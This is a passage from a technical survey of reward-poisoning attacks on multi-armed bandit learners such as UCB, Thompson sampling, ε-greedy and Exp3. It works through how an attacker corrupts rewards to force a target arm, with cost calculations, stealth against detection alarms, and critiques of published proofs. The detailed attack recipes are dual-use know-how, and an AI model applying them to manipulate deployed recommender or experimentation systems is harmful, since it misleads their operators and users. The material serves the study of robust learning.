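Suppose the attacker sets A's early rewards to 0. A's empirical mean is then 0 and B's is about 0.5, so the learner discards A once 0.5 exceeds 2√(27.6/N), which happens after about 443 pulls of each. Each fake zero changes A's reward by 0.9 on average, so the attacker changes rewards by about 400 in total. The learner then pulls B in all the remaining 999,000 rounds or so and loses 0.4 in each, or about 400,000 in total, because it never receives the data from A that would correct the mistake. It also discards A sooner than it would discard B without the attack, because the faked difference of 0.5 is larger than the true difference of 0.4.

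The attacker needs less total corruption if it sets B's rewards to 1 as well as setting A's to 0. The difference between the arms is then 1, and the learner discards A after 111 pulls of each arm, for a total corruption of about 155 units.

The attacker does have to be early. Once an honest run has passed 691 pulls of each arm, B is gone and no change to the rewards can bring it back. UCB never discards an arm for good, but its past data protect it in a similar way. If it has already pulled A 100,000 times at an average of 0.9, the attacker needs 80,000 zeros to drag that average down to 0.5. (Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case, where the attack is over before the learner makes its first choice.)

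### Why a predictable learner is exposed, and what randomising changes

The elimination attack works even if the attacker observes nothing. While both arms survive, the learner alternates between them, so the attacker knows in advance that A will come up in, say, every odd round. He can plan to report 0 for A in those rounds and leave the others alone. He needs a margin for luck, because B's empirical mean after 443 pulls typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.02. If it were 0.45, the learner would need 546 pulls of each arm to discard A. A plan that covers 550 pulls of A requires 495 units of corruption, which is still trivial.

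UCB chooses arms based on past rewards, so an attacker who sets every reward in advance can predict its choices, apart from how it breaks ties. For example, if he sets every reward to 0 for the first hundred rounds, he knows which arm UCB will pull in each of them. An oblivious attacker can therefore steer UCB through any period in which he sets every reward. A history-adaptive attacker can predict UCB from its log, so he is not limited to such periods.

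The attacker cannot predict the next arm if the learner draws its arms at random. If the elimination learner tosses a coin to pick between its surviving arms, the attacker no longer knows when A will come up. He has to set A's reward to 0 in all of roughly the first 886 rounds, which raises his total corruption from 400 to about 800. With ten arms, he would need ten times as much corruption as an attacker who sees the draw. These factors are small because a learner that has not yet formed a preference pulls every arm often.

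Randomising protects an arm far better when the learner rarely pulls it. In the earlier example, where the site showed A to 1% of its visitors, an attacker who committed first needed a hundred times as much corruption, because only about 1% of the changes reached the learner. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* proves a general bound for a block of rounds in which the learner's probabilities stay fixed. Apart from sampling noise, the attacker can shift an arm's average by at most twice the block's corruption divided by its number of rounds, however rarely the learner pulls the arm. Learners designed to withstand attackers who commit first rely on this dilution of the corruption.

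Randomising does not make a learner with logarithmic regret immune to an oblivious attacker, as Lykouris and colleagues prove for two arms. The better arm has mean 1/2 + Δ and the other has mean 1/2. For the first C rounds the attacker makes the better arm look as if its mean were 1/2 − Δ, and then stops. The attacker chooses C beforehand by studying the algorithm. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls an arm that looks inferior only about log T times in the whole run. The run splits into about log T stretches, each ending at three times the round in which it began. In at least one of these, from round C to round 3C, the learner is therefore expected to pull the better arm only a constant number of times, too few to detect that the arm has recovered.

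With Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the attacker uses about 2,000 units and the learner then loses about 2,000 over the next 20,000 rounds. The loss is therefore about equal to the amount the attacker uses, whereas against arm elimination it is a thousand times larger, and the proof guarantees this loss only with constant probability. But the attack works against every learner with this kind of regret guarantee, randomised or not.

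### The observation-free attack

For the standard learners the attacker can do much better. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attack with a target arm in which the attacker never looks at what the learner does. It has three phases:

1. For C₁ rounds, every arm pays 0, including the target.
2. For C₂ rounds, the target pays 1 and every other arm pays 0.
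3. For the rest of the run, the attacker changes nothing.

An attacker can set every arm's rewards to 0 for a time, including the target's. The learner then has no reason to prefer any arm, so it keeps pulling them all. By the end of this phase, each rival has collected so many zeros that the occasional honest reward later can't make up for them. The attackers studied by Jun and colleagues and by Liu and Shroff lower only the rivals' rewards. The learner then pulls the rivals too seldom to collect many bad rewards, so the attacker has to keep lowering each new one.

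Xu and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker changes at least one arm's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the corruption total of Lykouris and colleagues is at most this number, and an attack that changes rewards in few rounds also has a small corruption total.

**Against UCB.** Their version of UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

(empirical mean) + √(log T / n),

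where n is the arm's number of pulls. Unlike in the version of Jun and colleagues, the bonus uses the full length T of the run, so it does not creep up while an arm sits idle. Write μ for the target's true mean. The proof goes through the phases in order:

- During the all-zero phase every empirical mean is 0, so UCB always pulls whichever arm it has pulled least. The attacker chooses C₁ = K log T / μ², which gives each arm log T / μ² pulls. At that count the bonus is exactly μ, and so is every arm's index.
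- In the second phase the target's index rises above μ with its first reward of 1 and stays above it, so UCB pulls the target and ignores the rest. The attacker chooses C₂ large enough to lift the target's empirical mean to at least μ.
- Afterwards the target earns honest rewards with mean μ. Its empirical mean may dip below μ through bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − 1/T its bonus always more than covers the dip. The rivals' indices stay at μ because UCB never pulls them, so it goes on pulling the target until the end.

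With the two arms from before, B as the target and T = 1,000,000, μ is 0.5 and log T / μ² is about 55. The attacker can use 112 all-zero rounds, after which each arm has 56 zeros and an index of 0.497, and then 112 rounds in which only B gives a reward. After these 224 altered rounds, UCB pulls B about 999,800 times in a row and loses 0.4 each time. The calculation does not involve A's mean, so the plan would be the same if that mean were 0.6 or 1.

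What does matter is how far the target's mean lies above the lowest possible reward. The attacker needs the rivals' indices to end up no higher than μ. He can't push their empirical means below 0, so all he can do is shrink their bonuses, and bringing a bonus down to μ takes log T / μ² pulls. Halving μ therefore makes the all-zero phase four times as long. With C₂ = C₁ × μ/(1 − μ), as in the proof, the whole attack takes K log T / (μ²(1 − μ)) rounds. For three arms and a million rounds, that comes to:

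| Target's true mean | Zeros needed on each arm | Altered rounds in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | about 330 |
| 0.2 | 346 | about 1,300 |
| 0.05 | 5,527 | about 17,500 |
| 0.01 | 138,156 | about 419,000 |

If visitors click on the target 1% of the time, which is closer to real web traffic than article C's 20%, the attacker would have to spoil two fifths of the rounds in a million-visitor run. That fraction still shrinks toward zero as T grows, but "a logarithmic number of rounds" is a misleading description of such a case. If the target never earns anything, the formula gives no finite number.

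Against Thompson sampling, the rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner uses Beta posteriors, the usual choice for clicks. After s clicks in n displays, an arm's posterior is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). In the all-zero phase the learner again spreads its pulls roughly evenly, because an arm with fewer zeros has a wider posterior and is more likely to produce the highest draw.

If an arm has paid 0 in all of its n pulls, the chance that a draw from its posterior exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. After 56 zeros, the chance of a draw above 0.4 is about one in four trillion. In the example with A and B, the target's draws would almost always stay above 0.4 after the second phase, so Thompson sampling would be very unlikely to pull A again in a million rounds.

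The theorem gives an attack cost of order 2ᴷ log T / μ². The factor 2ᴷ comes from the start of the second phase, when the target arm must have the highest posterior sample before it can receive its first reward of 1. The proof puts the probability of this at only about 1/2ᴷ⁻¹. But the posteriors are nearly identical at that point, so each arm should have a probability of about 1/K. The exponential factor therefore probably comes from a loose step in the proof, not from a real obstacle to attacking a learner with many arms.

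An ε-greedy learner with a fixed exploration rate ε never stops pulling the rival arms at random, so they continue to collect honest rewards after the attack ends. The attacker has to offset all of those rewards in advance. The theorem puts the attack cost at about Tε/μ + K, up to logarithmic factors, which grows as T^(2/3) if ε is T^(−1/3). The constants in the proof are of little practical use. With T = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01, two arms and μ = 0.5, the proof requires about 829,000 all-zero rounds, because it allows for log T times the expected number of random pulls. A rough calculation suggests that somewhat over 8,000 would be enough. The rival arm can expect 5,000 random pulls worth 4,500 in honest rewards, and 4,000 zeros would hold its average to 0.5.

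### The experiments, and how far the result extends

Xu and colleagues simulated two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the 0.8 arm as the target. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, they used 34 all-zero rounds and 66 rounds in which only the target gave a reward, altering 0.2% of the run. Their proof for UCB would use about 135 target-only rounds, but its argument needs only half that many when there are two arms. Against ε-greedy, they used 150 rounds of each kind. Without an attack, all three learners almost always pulled the better arm. Under attack, UCB and Thompson sampling hardly ever pulled it after the all-zero phase, and ε-greedy pulled it only when exploring.

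In further simulations the best arm had mean 1, the target had mean 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and each experiment ran 100 times. Non-target pulls grew in proportion to log T for UCB and Thompson sampling and to T^(2/3) for ε-greedy, as the theorems predict. Every simulation had two arms and a target with a fairly high mean, so the simulations don't test the exponential factor for Thompson sampling or the targets for which the attack needs a large amount of corruption.

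Xu and colleagues also prove a broader but weaker result about algorithms they call mean-based, which choose arms using only each arm's empirical mean and number of pulls. Such a learner is more likely to pull an arm with a higher mean, and becomes less likely to pull an arm that looks inferior as it gathers more data on that arm. For any mean-based learner with sublinear regret, there is some bandit problem on which an attacker can cause linear regret by altering a vanishing share of the rounds.

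The proof uses the learner's low regret on a harmless problem to show that it fails on an attacked one. In the harmless problem, one arm always gives a reward of 1/8 and the other always gives 1/4. A learner with sublinear regret will typically pull the worse arm at most k times, for some small k. In the attacked problem, the best arm gives 1 and the target has mean 1/2, but the attacker sets all rewards to zero for the first 14k rounds. At least one arm collects 7k zeros, and the proof lets that be the best arm. Even if its next k pulls all give 1, its average rises only to k/(8k) = 1/8, while the target's average stays above 1/4. The best arm now looks no better than the worse arm of the harmless problem, so the learner rarely pulls it k times, and the learner's expected regret is at least T/16.

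Exp3, an algorithm for the adversarial bandit problem, falls outside this class because it does not rely on empirical means. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, including these. However, Exp3 can't take full advantage of rewards that are mostly uncorrupted.

### Which attacker it takes

The basic attack needs only an oblivious attacker, who can choose every altered reward before the first round. The attacker must know the length of the run, the algorithm and the target arm's true mean μ, because these determine C₁ and C₂. Against UCB, the attacker can safely use an underestimate of μ, because a rival arm whose index ends up below μ is no threat. However, an estimate of half the true mean makes the all-zero phase roughly four times as long.

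Xu and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker who doesn't know the target's mean. He starts the all-zero phase without fixing its length, and records the target's true rewards while the learner receives zeros. He stops once a lower confidence limit for the target's mean is at least twice the width √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. Then he sets C₁ and C₂ as if that lower limit were the true mean. The number of rounds he alters against UCB is still of order K log T / μ². In the example with A and B, however, he would typically need about 500 pulls of the target before stopping, and would alter around 1,500 rounds instead of 224.

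In this version the attacker still doesn't see the current draw, but he now has to count past pulls of the target, which makes him history-adaptive. He could avoid the counting if he saw the true reward of every arm in every round, as the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues allows. On a news site he would not see them all, because nobody finds out whether a visitor would have clicked on an article that the site did not show.

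## What does an oracle attacker know, and can an attacker do as well without it?

An oracle attacker knows the true mean reward of every arm, so he can work out how much to lower the other arms' rewards to make the target arm look best. An attacker without that knowledge can do nearly as well. He sees the true reward in each round before he changes it, so he can estimate the means, and where rewards have a known minimum he may not need estimates. Both attackers see which arm the learner has pulled before they act, unlike attackers who must commit to their changes before the pull.

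### The oracle attack

In the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues, the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner pulls a rival arm i, he subtracts

max(μᵢ − μ_target + m, 0),

where m is a positive margin that he chooses. With m = 0.05, this gives the 0.45 and 0.35 taken off articles A and B on the news site. A rival already more than m below the target loses nothing.

The proof that this works takes four steps:

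1. Subtracting the same amount from every reward of an arm shifts the arm's mean and leaves the noise as it was. The learner therefore receives exactly what it would receive from a different, honest bandit problem, in which the target keeps its true mean and every rival's mean is at least m lower.
2. A learner with logarithmic regret has that guarantee on the altered problem too. Its regret there, measured in altered rewards, is at most C log T for some constant C.
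3. In the altered problem, each pull of a rival adds at least m to the regret. The expected number of rival pulls is therefore at most (C/m) log T, and the target gets all the other rounds.
4. The attacker pays only when the learner pulls a rival, and the most he pays for one pull is the largest gap plus m. His expected cost is at most that amount times (C/m) log T.

The attacker uses the true means and the identity of the current arm, but not the current reward, the earlier rounds or the length of the run. The attacker only needs the learner to have low regret, though the second step requires that guarantee to hold on every bandit problem of the same kind, not just the true one. A learner that did well only when one particular arm was best might resist the attack, but it would be of little use.

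The argument does not require logarithmic regret. If regret grows as √T, the number of rival pulls and the attack cost also grow as √T, and the attack still succeeds.

### Choosing the margin

Consider a bandit that runs for a million rounds on three arms with means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and noise σ = 0.1, where the attacker's target is the arm with mean 0.5. To make the other two arms look worse than the target by a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward of the best arm and 0.2 from every reward of the second, so both appear to have a mean of 0.4.

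Under UCB, a rival's index after N pulls is about 0.4 + 0.3√(log t / N). The target's index settles just above 0.5, because UCB pulls the target so often that its bonus shrinks to about 0.001. UCB therefore pulls a rival only while 0.3√(log t / N) is above 0.1. At the end of the run log t is 13.8, so UCB has pulled each rival about 9 × 13.8 = 124 times. The attacker lowers the reward by 0.5 on each pull of the best arm and by 0.2 on each pull of the second, a total of about 87. UCB spends the other 999,750 rounds on the target and loses 0.4 of reward in each, or about 400,000 in total.

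With a margin of 0.5, the attacker subtracts 0.9 and 0.6 from the two rivals' rewards, so both appear to have a mean of 0. UCB then pulls each rival only about 5 times, and the attacker subtracts a total of about 5 × (0.9 + 0.6) = 7.5.

In general UCB pulls each rival about 9σ² log T / m² times, and each pull costs the attacker the gap plus m. Doubling the margin cuts the number of pulls to a quarter, while the change per pull less than doubles. Against UCB the bigger margin is therefore always cheaper, until UCB pulls each rival only once:

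| Margin | Taken off the 0.9 arm | Taken off the 0.6 arm | Pulls of each rival | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | about 500 | about 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 124 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 31 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 |

These pull counts ignore bad luck, and the proven upper bound is again about four times higher.

In the last row, 1.12 is 3σ√(log T), the size of UCB's bonus for an arm it has pulled once. A margin larger than this doesn't reduce the cost further, since UCB has to try every arm at least once. Jun and colleagues likewise find in their supplement that if the attacker knows T and the learner behaves like UCB, the best margin grows as √(log T). The total cost is then of order K√(log T) instead of log T.

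A smaller margin can still be preferable, because a large one may produce implausible rewards. A margin of 1.12 turns a reward of 0.9 into −0.62, which is impossible for clicks or ratings and suspicious for almost any other kind of reward. More importantly, some learners can be attacked with less total change to the rewards if the margin is small. An ε-greedy learner with εₜ = 3/t pulls each of the three arms about 14 times at random over a million rounds, whatever the margin. As long as the target's average stays on top, the attacker has to alter about 14 pulls of each rival. The total change is 14 × 0.7 = 10 with a margin of 0.1 and 14 × 1.5 = 21 with a margin of 0.5. A small margin also means altering a few extra pulls early on, when noise can still put a rival ahead. So an attacker who knows the means but not the learner can be sure of success, but can't tell which margin will require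 the least change.

### Why he lowers the rivals instead of raising the target

Raising the target would mean changing the reward in nearly every round, as on the news site. Here the attacker would have to add 0.5 each time to put the target 0.1 above the best arm, and the changes would total close to 500,000 instead of 87.

The attacker can't get around this by raising the target's rewards for a while and then stopping. If he adds 0.5 to each of the target's first 1,000 rewards, 500 in total, the target's average is 1.0, but each unaltered reward after that brings it closer to 0.5. After 1,250 pulls of the target, its average is down to 0.9, level with the best arm, and UCB will have returned to the best arm by then, if not sooner. To keep the target's average 0.5 too high after N pulls, he needs to have added 0.5 × N in total, whenever he did it. A rival's falsified average lasts much longer,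 because the learner stops pulling the rival and so stops collecting the unaltered rewards that would correct it.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker can push the rivals below the target and keep doing so during the run. An attacker who can only insert plausible records before deployment may have to raise the target. Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that if the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the most efficient attacks on UCB must spend a substantial share of their fake records on the target itself.

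### The constant attack

The simplest attack that doesn't use the arms' means subtracts the same fixed amount A from every rival's rewards. Jun and colleagues prove that this constant attack works if and only if A exceeds the largest gap. In the example the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so A has to be more than 0.4.

If the attacker guesses too low, with A = 0.35 for example, the best arm still looks best and the learner pulls it almost all the time. The attacker then changes the reward by 0.35 in nearly every round, a total of about 350,000 over the run, while the learner loses almost nothing. If A is exactly 0.4, the best arm and the target look equally good, and a learner such as UCB divides its pulls between them, so the total change to the rewards is still proportional to T.

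Jun and colleagues tested both sides of the threshold with two arms with means 1 and 0, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. With A = 1.2, ε-greedy and UCB both pulled the target in almost every round, but with A = 0.8 the attack failed. Liu and Shroff extend the condition to a separate constant for each rival. The attack succeeds if and only if each constant exceeds its rival's gap, and the total change to the rewards is on the order of the sum of the constants times log T.

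A constant attack takes more than necessary off the rewards of some rival arms, so against ε-greedy it changes rewards by more in total than the oracle attack does. Taking 0.5 off both rivals gives a total of about 14 × 1.0 = 14, compared with 10 for the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1. Against UCB in the example, the constant attack has the smaller total, 66 compared with the oracle's 87. Taking 0.5 off the second arm instead of 0.2 leaves it 0.4 below the target instead of 0.1, so UCB pulls it about 8 times instead of 124.

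The hard part is knowing that A is large enough, but an attacker often knows the range of possible rewards, which helps. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, both before and after the attack, and has the attacker report 0 whenever the learner pulls a rival. The attacker doesn't have to estimate anything or even look at the reward. All rivals then appear to have a mean of 0, and the target leads them by its own mean, μ. For a learner with the usual guarantee that regret is of order log T divided by the gap, the four steps above give a cost of order (K − 1) log T / μ².

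In the example, this has the same effect as the oracle attack with a margin of 0.5, and it changes the rewards by the same total of 7.5. The oracle attacker can't do better, because he can't report less than 0 either, and against UCB a larger margin always reduces the total change. If the target's mean were 0.05, both attacks would need about 500 pulls of each rival. If it were 0, neither would work, because the rivals would look as good as the target.

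Bounding rewards between 0 and 1 also removes the advantage in the last row of the table. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB then keeps its regret sublinear against any attacker whose total changes are of smaller order than log T. So with bounded rewards, no attack that works on every learner with logarithmic regret can succeed with total changes of only √(log T).

### Estimating the gaps during the attack

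If rewards have no known minimum, as with Gaussian noise, the attacker can't report the lowest value. But unlike the learner, he sees the original rewards. Liu and Shroff's "adaptive attack by constant estimation", or ACE, uses them to put an upper limit on each gap and then subtracts that limit from the reward.

The attacker keeps his own average of the true rewards for each arm. After n pulls of an arm, his confidence radius for it is

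β(n) = √((2σ²/n) × log(π²Kn² / 3δ)),

where δ is the probability of error that he is willing to accept. The odd expression inside the logarithm makes the errors add up correctly. The chance that the average of n rewards is off by more than β(n) is at most 6δ/(π²Kn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so adding these chances over all n and all K arms gives exactly δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every average is within its radius of the true mean throughout the run.

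When the learner pulls rival i, having pulled it Nᵢ times and the target N times, the attacker subtracts

(his average for i) − (his average for the target) + β(Nᵢ) + β(N),

or nothing if this is negative. As long as the averages are within their radii, the amount is larger than the true gap. It plays the part of the constant in Liu and Shroff's per-arm version of the constant attack, except that the attacker recalculates it at every pull.

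In the example, with δ = 0.05, β(1) is 0.325. If he has seen one reward from the best arm and one from the target, he takes about 0.4 + 0.325 + 0.325 = 1.05 off the best arm's reward, more than twice the oracle's 0.5. After 10 pulls of that arm and 100 of the target he takes off about 0.6, and after 100 and 10,000 he takes off about 0.46, a little less than the oracle.

Liu and Shroff's Theorem 4 covers any learner that has logarithmic regret with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, ACE makes the learner pull the target in all but o(T) rounds, and no single change exceeds the true gap by more than 2β(Nᵢ) + 2β(N). Since β shrinks as the counts grow, this excess is never more than 4β(1), and the total cost is at most of order

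(the sum over rivals of gap + 4β(1)) × log T.

This attack therefore changes rewards by at most a constant more per rival pull than the oracle attack does. In the example, 4β(1) is 1.3, three times the largest gap, but that is a worst case for the first few pulls and is not very informative about later ones.

The proof has a weak step, however. The oracle attack limits rival pulls by keeping every rival a fixed distance m below the target. Under ACE the only distance comes from the two radii, which shrink towards zero. Liu and Shroff carry over the argument for fixed constants without allowing for this, and against UCB it seems to matter. After n pulls, a rival's altered average is below the target's mean by roughly the average of the radii used so far, about 4σ√(log n / n) for large n. The rival's bonus is 3σ√(log t / n). Both shrink as 1/√n, so which is larger depends only on the logarithms,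 and UCB keeps returning to the rival until 16 log n exceeds 9 log t. By this rough calculation, rival pulls grow as T^(9/16), not as log T. That is still a vanishing share of the rounds, so the attack succeeds, but it requires more manipulation than the theorem states.

Adding a fixed margin to the radii would restore the distance. Rangi and colleagues, who describe a similar attack in an appendix, double the estimated gap instead. A rival that is 0.4 better than the target then looks at least 0.4 worse. Their version works less well against rivals that are nearly as good as the target, because doubling a tiny gap leaves it tiny. Their bound on the number of changes also grows as the smallest gap shrinks.

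Neither repair solves a second, more general problem. If the attacker keeps revising the amount, the means of the rewards the learner sees will drift, but a guarantee for stochastic bandits assumes fixed means. For particular learners such as UCB, one can check directly that the drift doesn't hurt the attacker. To cover "any bandit algorithm", as Liu and Shroff put it, the proof would need a stronger guarantee than the one they assume.

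ACE has been presented as the first proof that no good learner can be immune to online poisoning, but the oracle attack is enough to prove this. A robust learner would have to withstand every attacker, including one who happens to guess the right constants, and the oracle attack shows that this attacker would succeed. ACE adds a way for an attacker to find out how much to alter the rewards without relying on luck.

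### The simulations

Liu and Shroff tested ACE on two arms with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. The target had mean 0 and the rival had mean Δ, which they varied. They averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 rounds against each of ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling.

With a gap of 1, all three learners pulled the target in nearly all rounds under attack. The attack cost was small compared with the learner's losses and rose with the gap. It was higher for UCB than for the other two, which Liu and Shroff attribute to UCB's exploration. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy settle quickly on the arm that seems best, while UCB keeps testing the rival arm.

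The experiments also included the two attacks that Jun and colleagues had designed for particular learners. ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than the specialised attack against ε-greedy, and a much higher one against UCB. One would expect this from how the two learners explore. Most of ε-greedy's pulls of the rival arm happen at random, so an attacker can't prevent them by knowing the algorithm. UCB's depend on how bad the rival looks, and the attack designed for UCB lowers the rival's average so far that UCB doesn't pull it again for a long time. The result is also consistent with the margin under ACE shrinking too fast. The experiments used only one run length, which can't separate the two explanations, and only two arms.

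### Learners that make no assumption about the rewards

Exp3 and other algorithms for the adversarial bandit problem avoid the difficulty with drifting means because their guarantees don't require fixed means. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm, draws arms in proportion to the weights, and cuts an arm's weight whenever that arm returns a loss. Its regret is of order √T.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, attack learners of this kind. Their attacker sees the chosen arm and its loss, and may replace the loss with any value between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know the future losses or the algorithm. It knows only that the learner's regret grows as T^α, for a known α between 1/2 and 1, and an upper bound on α is enough. Higher losses are worse, so a rival arm looks worst when its loss is 1.

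They first assume that the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker then reports a loss of 1 for every rival, equivalent to a reward of 0, and leaves the target alone. The learner's guarantee still holds for these altered losses, and each pull of a rival adds at least ρ to its regret. If the regret is at most M × T^α for some constant M, the learner pulls rivals at most M × T^α / ρ times. Each change is at most 1, so the total change to the losses has the same limit. This is the oracle proof with ρ as the margin, but the attacker doesn't need to know or estimate the means.

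If the target can have the maximum loss, reporting 1 for the rivals doesn't make them look worse than it. The attacker must then improve the target as well, and these changes add up because the learner pulls it nearly all the time. Ma and Zhou therefore shrink the improvement over time. In round t the attacker makes sure that the target's reported loss is at least t^(−b) below 1, for some b that he picks. A larger b reduces the total change to the target's losses, which is of order T^(1−b). But it also gives the learner less reason to avoid the rivals, which it may pull up to about T^(α+b) times. These two quantities balance at b = (1 − α)/2, where the total change to all losses is of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 that means T^(3/4), compared with √T in the easier case.

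Their lower bound applies to attacks that work on every learner with regret of order T^α. Against at least one such learner, any such attack must change the losses by a total of at least order T^α. The proof uses Exp3 with a learning rate of order T^(−α), so the learner adjusts slowly. There are two arms, a good arm whose loss is always 0 and the target, whose loss is always 0.5. Exp3 starts out pulling both equally often and lowers an arm's probability only in response to losses from that arm. To drive the good arm's probability from one half to almost nothing, the attacker must make its observed losses add up to about one half divided by the learning rate, which is of order T^α. The attacker has to forge all of this loss because the arm's true losses are 0.

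This bound matches the attack's cost up to a constant when the target's loss stays away from the maximum. In the harder case, the two differ. For α = 1/2, the attack's cost is of order T^(3/4), but the bound guarantees only √T. Ma and Zhou leave this gap open. The bound also comes from a deliberately slow learner, so it doesn't apply to every learner. For example, the cost of attacking UCB with a known reward range is only a multiple of log T.

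In their experiments they ran two arms for up to a million rounds and averaged over 10 runs. In the easier problem the target's loss was always 0.5 and the rival's 0, and in the harder one they were 1 and 0. Besides Exp3 they attacked ExpRb, a version that Yang and colleagues designed to withstand corruption up to a budget that its user sets in advance. At a million rounds the results were:

| Learner | Easier problem: rounds on target | Cost | Harder problem: rounds on target | Cost |
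|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.5 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.7 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.9 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Without an attack, Exp3 pulled the target in about 1.5% of rounds in the easier problem and 0.8% in the harder one. A more cautious ExpRb clearly forces the attacker to alter the losses more. In the last row of the harder problem, the attacker alters the losses by about half a unit per round and gets the target pulled only half the time, which is hardly a successful attack. With the two larger budgets, however, ExpRb no longer guarantees regret of order √T. With the budget T^0.5, it keeps this guarantee but offers little protection.

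Attacking Exp3 also takes much more corruption than attacking UCB. Reporting the worst value for every rival arm took a total corruption of 14,500 here and 7.5 in the earlier example with UCB. The two problems differ in their gaps and noise, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference arises because Exp3's regret grows as √T instead of log T. Exp3 explores for longer, so the attacker has to corrupt more rounds.

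Ma and Zhou also point out that sublinear regret, which protects a stochastic bandit from target-arm attacks, doesn't protect an adversarial one. Suppose one arm has a loss of 0.999 in each of a million rounds and the other a loss of 1. Always pulling the second arm gives a regret of 1,000, which is √T, so an algorithm can meet its regret guarantee while pulling whichever arm the attacker prefers.

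### What the true means are worth

An attacker who knows the arms' mean rewards can choose the right amount of corruption in the first round and never change it, which may help him avoid detection. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the learner an alarm. After each pull, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average reward, with the same radius β(n) that ACE uses, and raises the alarm if the intervals for one arm at different times have no point in common. Unpoisoned data trigger the alarm with probability at most δ.

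An attacker who doesn't know the means is in trouble if the learner pulls a good rival first, because he hasn't yet seen a reward from the target and can't tell how far to go. In the example, a first reward of 0.9 that he leaves alone gives an interval from about 0.58 to 1.22. If he later drags that arm's average down to 0.4, the new interval stops overlapping with the first after about six pulls. The oracle attacker takes 0.5 off the first reward like all the others. The altered rewards are then draws from a single distribution, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than with honest data. (Wang and colleagues show that attackers without the means can sometimes escape it too, if the first reward happens to be low enough.)

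An oracle attacker can't tell from the arms' means how the learner will react, and that reaction determines how much he must change the rewards in total. The means don't help him reduce the random pulls of an ε-greedy learner, or choose the margin that requires the least change for a learner he hasn't identified. Jun and colleagues report that their attack on UCB can beat the oracle attack without using the means, but they compare it with an oracle whose margin stays the same as T grows. If the oracle also knows T and that he faces UCB, he can use the margin of 3σ√(log T) from the table, and his total change to the rewards is then of order K√(log T), the same as theirs. Both attacks can change the rewards so little because the attacker knows the algorithm and the length of the run.

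## How is UCB attacked, and what is the least it can cost?

An attacker who knows that the learner runs UCB can work out how long a falsely low reward will keep it from pulling an arm. UCB returns to a neglected arm only when the arm's bonus has grown enough to offset its low average. The bonus, 3σ√(log t / N), depends only on the noise level σ, the round number t and the number N of times the learner has pulled the arm. The attacker knows all three, so he can lower a rival arm's average far enough that UCB does not pull it again for the rest of the run. Over T rounds, the total change to the rewards that this requires grows only as √(log T), and no attack on UCB can achieve a lower order.

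### What one altered reward can do

Suppose a rival has mean 0.9, the target has mean 0.5, σ = 0.1 and the run lasts T = 10 million rounds. After one pull, the rival's bonus in round t is 0.3√(log t), which is 0.79 in round 1,000, 1.12 in round one million and 1.20 in round ten million. If the rival's average after that pull is more than 1.20 below the target's, UCB will not pull the rival again before the run ends.

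Zuo describes the attack that follows from this when the attacker knows T. UCB begins by pulling each arm once. If the target comes first, the attacker lowers each rival's first reward to 3σ√(log T) below the target's, and a few σ further in case the target's first reward was unusually high. With an allowance of 3σ, the attacker changes the rival's first reward from 0.9 to −1.0 and makes no further changes. This single change of 1.9 makes UCB pull the target in every remaining round and lose 0.4 each time, about four million in total.

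It pays to act on the very first pull. If UCB has already pulled the rival N times, the attacker needs to get the average of all N rewards down, by the gap plus whatever bonus the rival will have at the end of the run. The total change is then

N × gap + 3σ√(N log T).

Both terms grow with N. In the example, the expression gives 1.6 for one pull, 7.8 for ten pulls and about 73 for 145 pulls. The oracle attack with a margin of 0.1 also costs about 73 here, because UCB then pulls the rival 145 times.

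### The attack of Jun and colleagues

Jun and colleagues designed their attack before Zuo's, and it doesn't need T or the true means. The attacker does nothing in the first K rounds, in which UCB tries each arm once. After that, whenever UCB pulls a rival, he makes the smallest reduction that gives

(rival's average) ≤ (target's average) − 2β(N) − Δ₀,

where N is the number of pulls of the target so far, β is the confidence radius that Liu and Shroff's ACE also uses, and Δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. The rival's average includes the altered rewards. The attacker never touches the target's rewards, so the target's average is honest.

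Solving the condition for the change α in the current round gives

α = (sum of the rival's true rewards) − (sum of earlier changes to the rival) − Nᵢ × (target's average − 2β(N) − Δ₀),

or zero if this is negative. Nᵢ is the number of pulls of the rival, including the current one. Everything on the right is in the attacker's own records.

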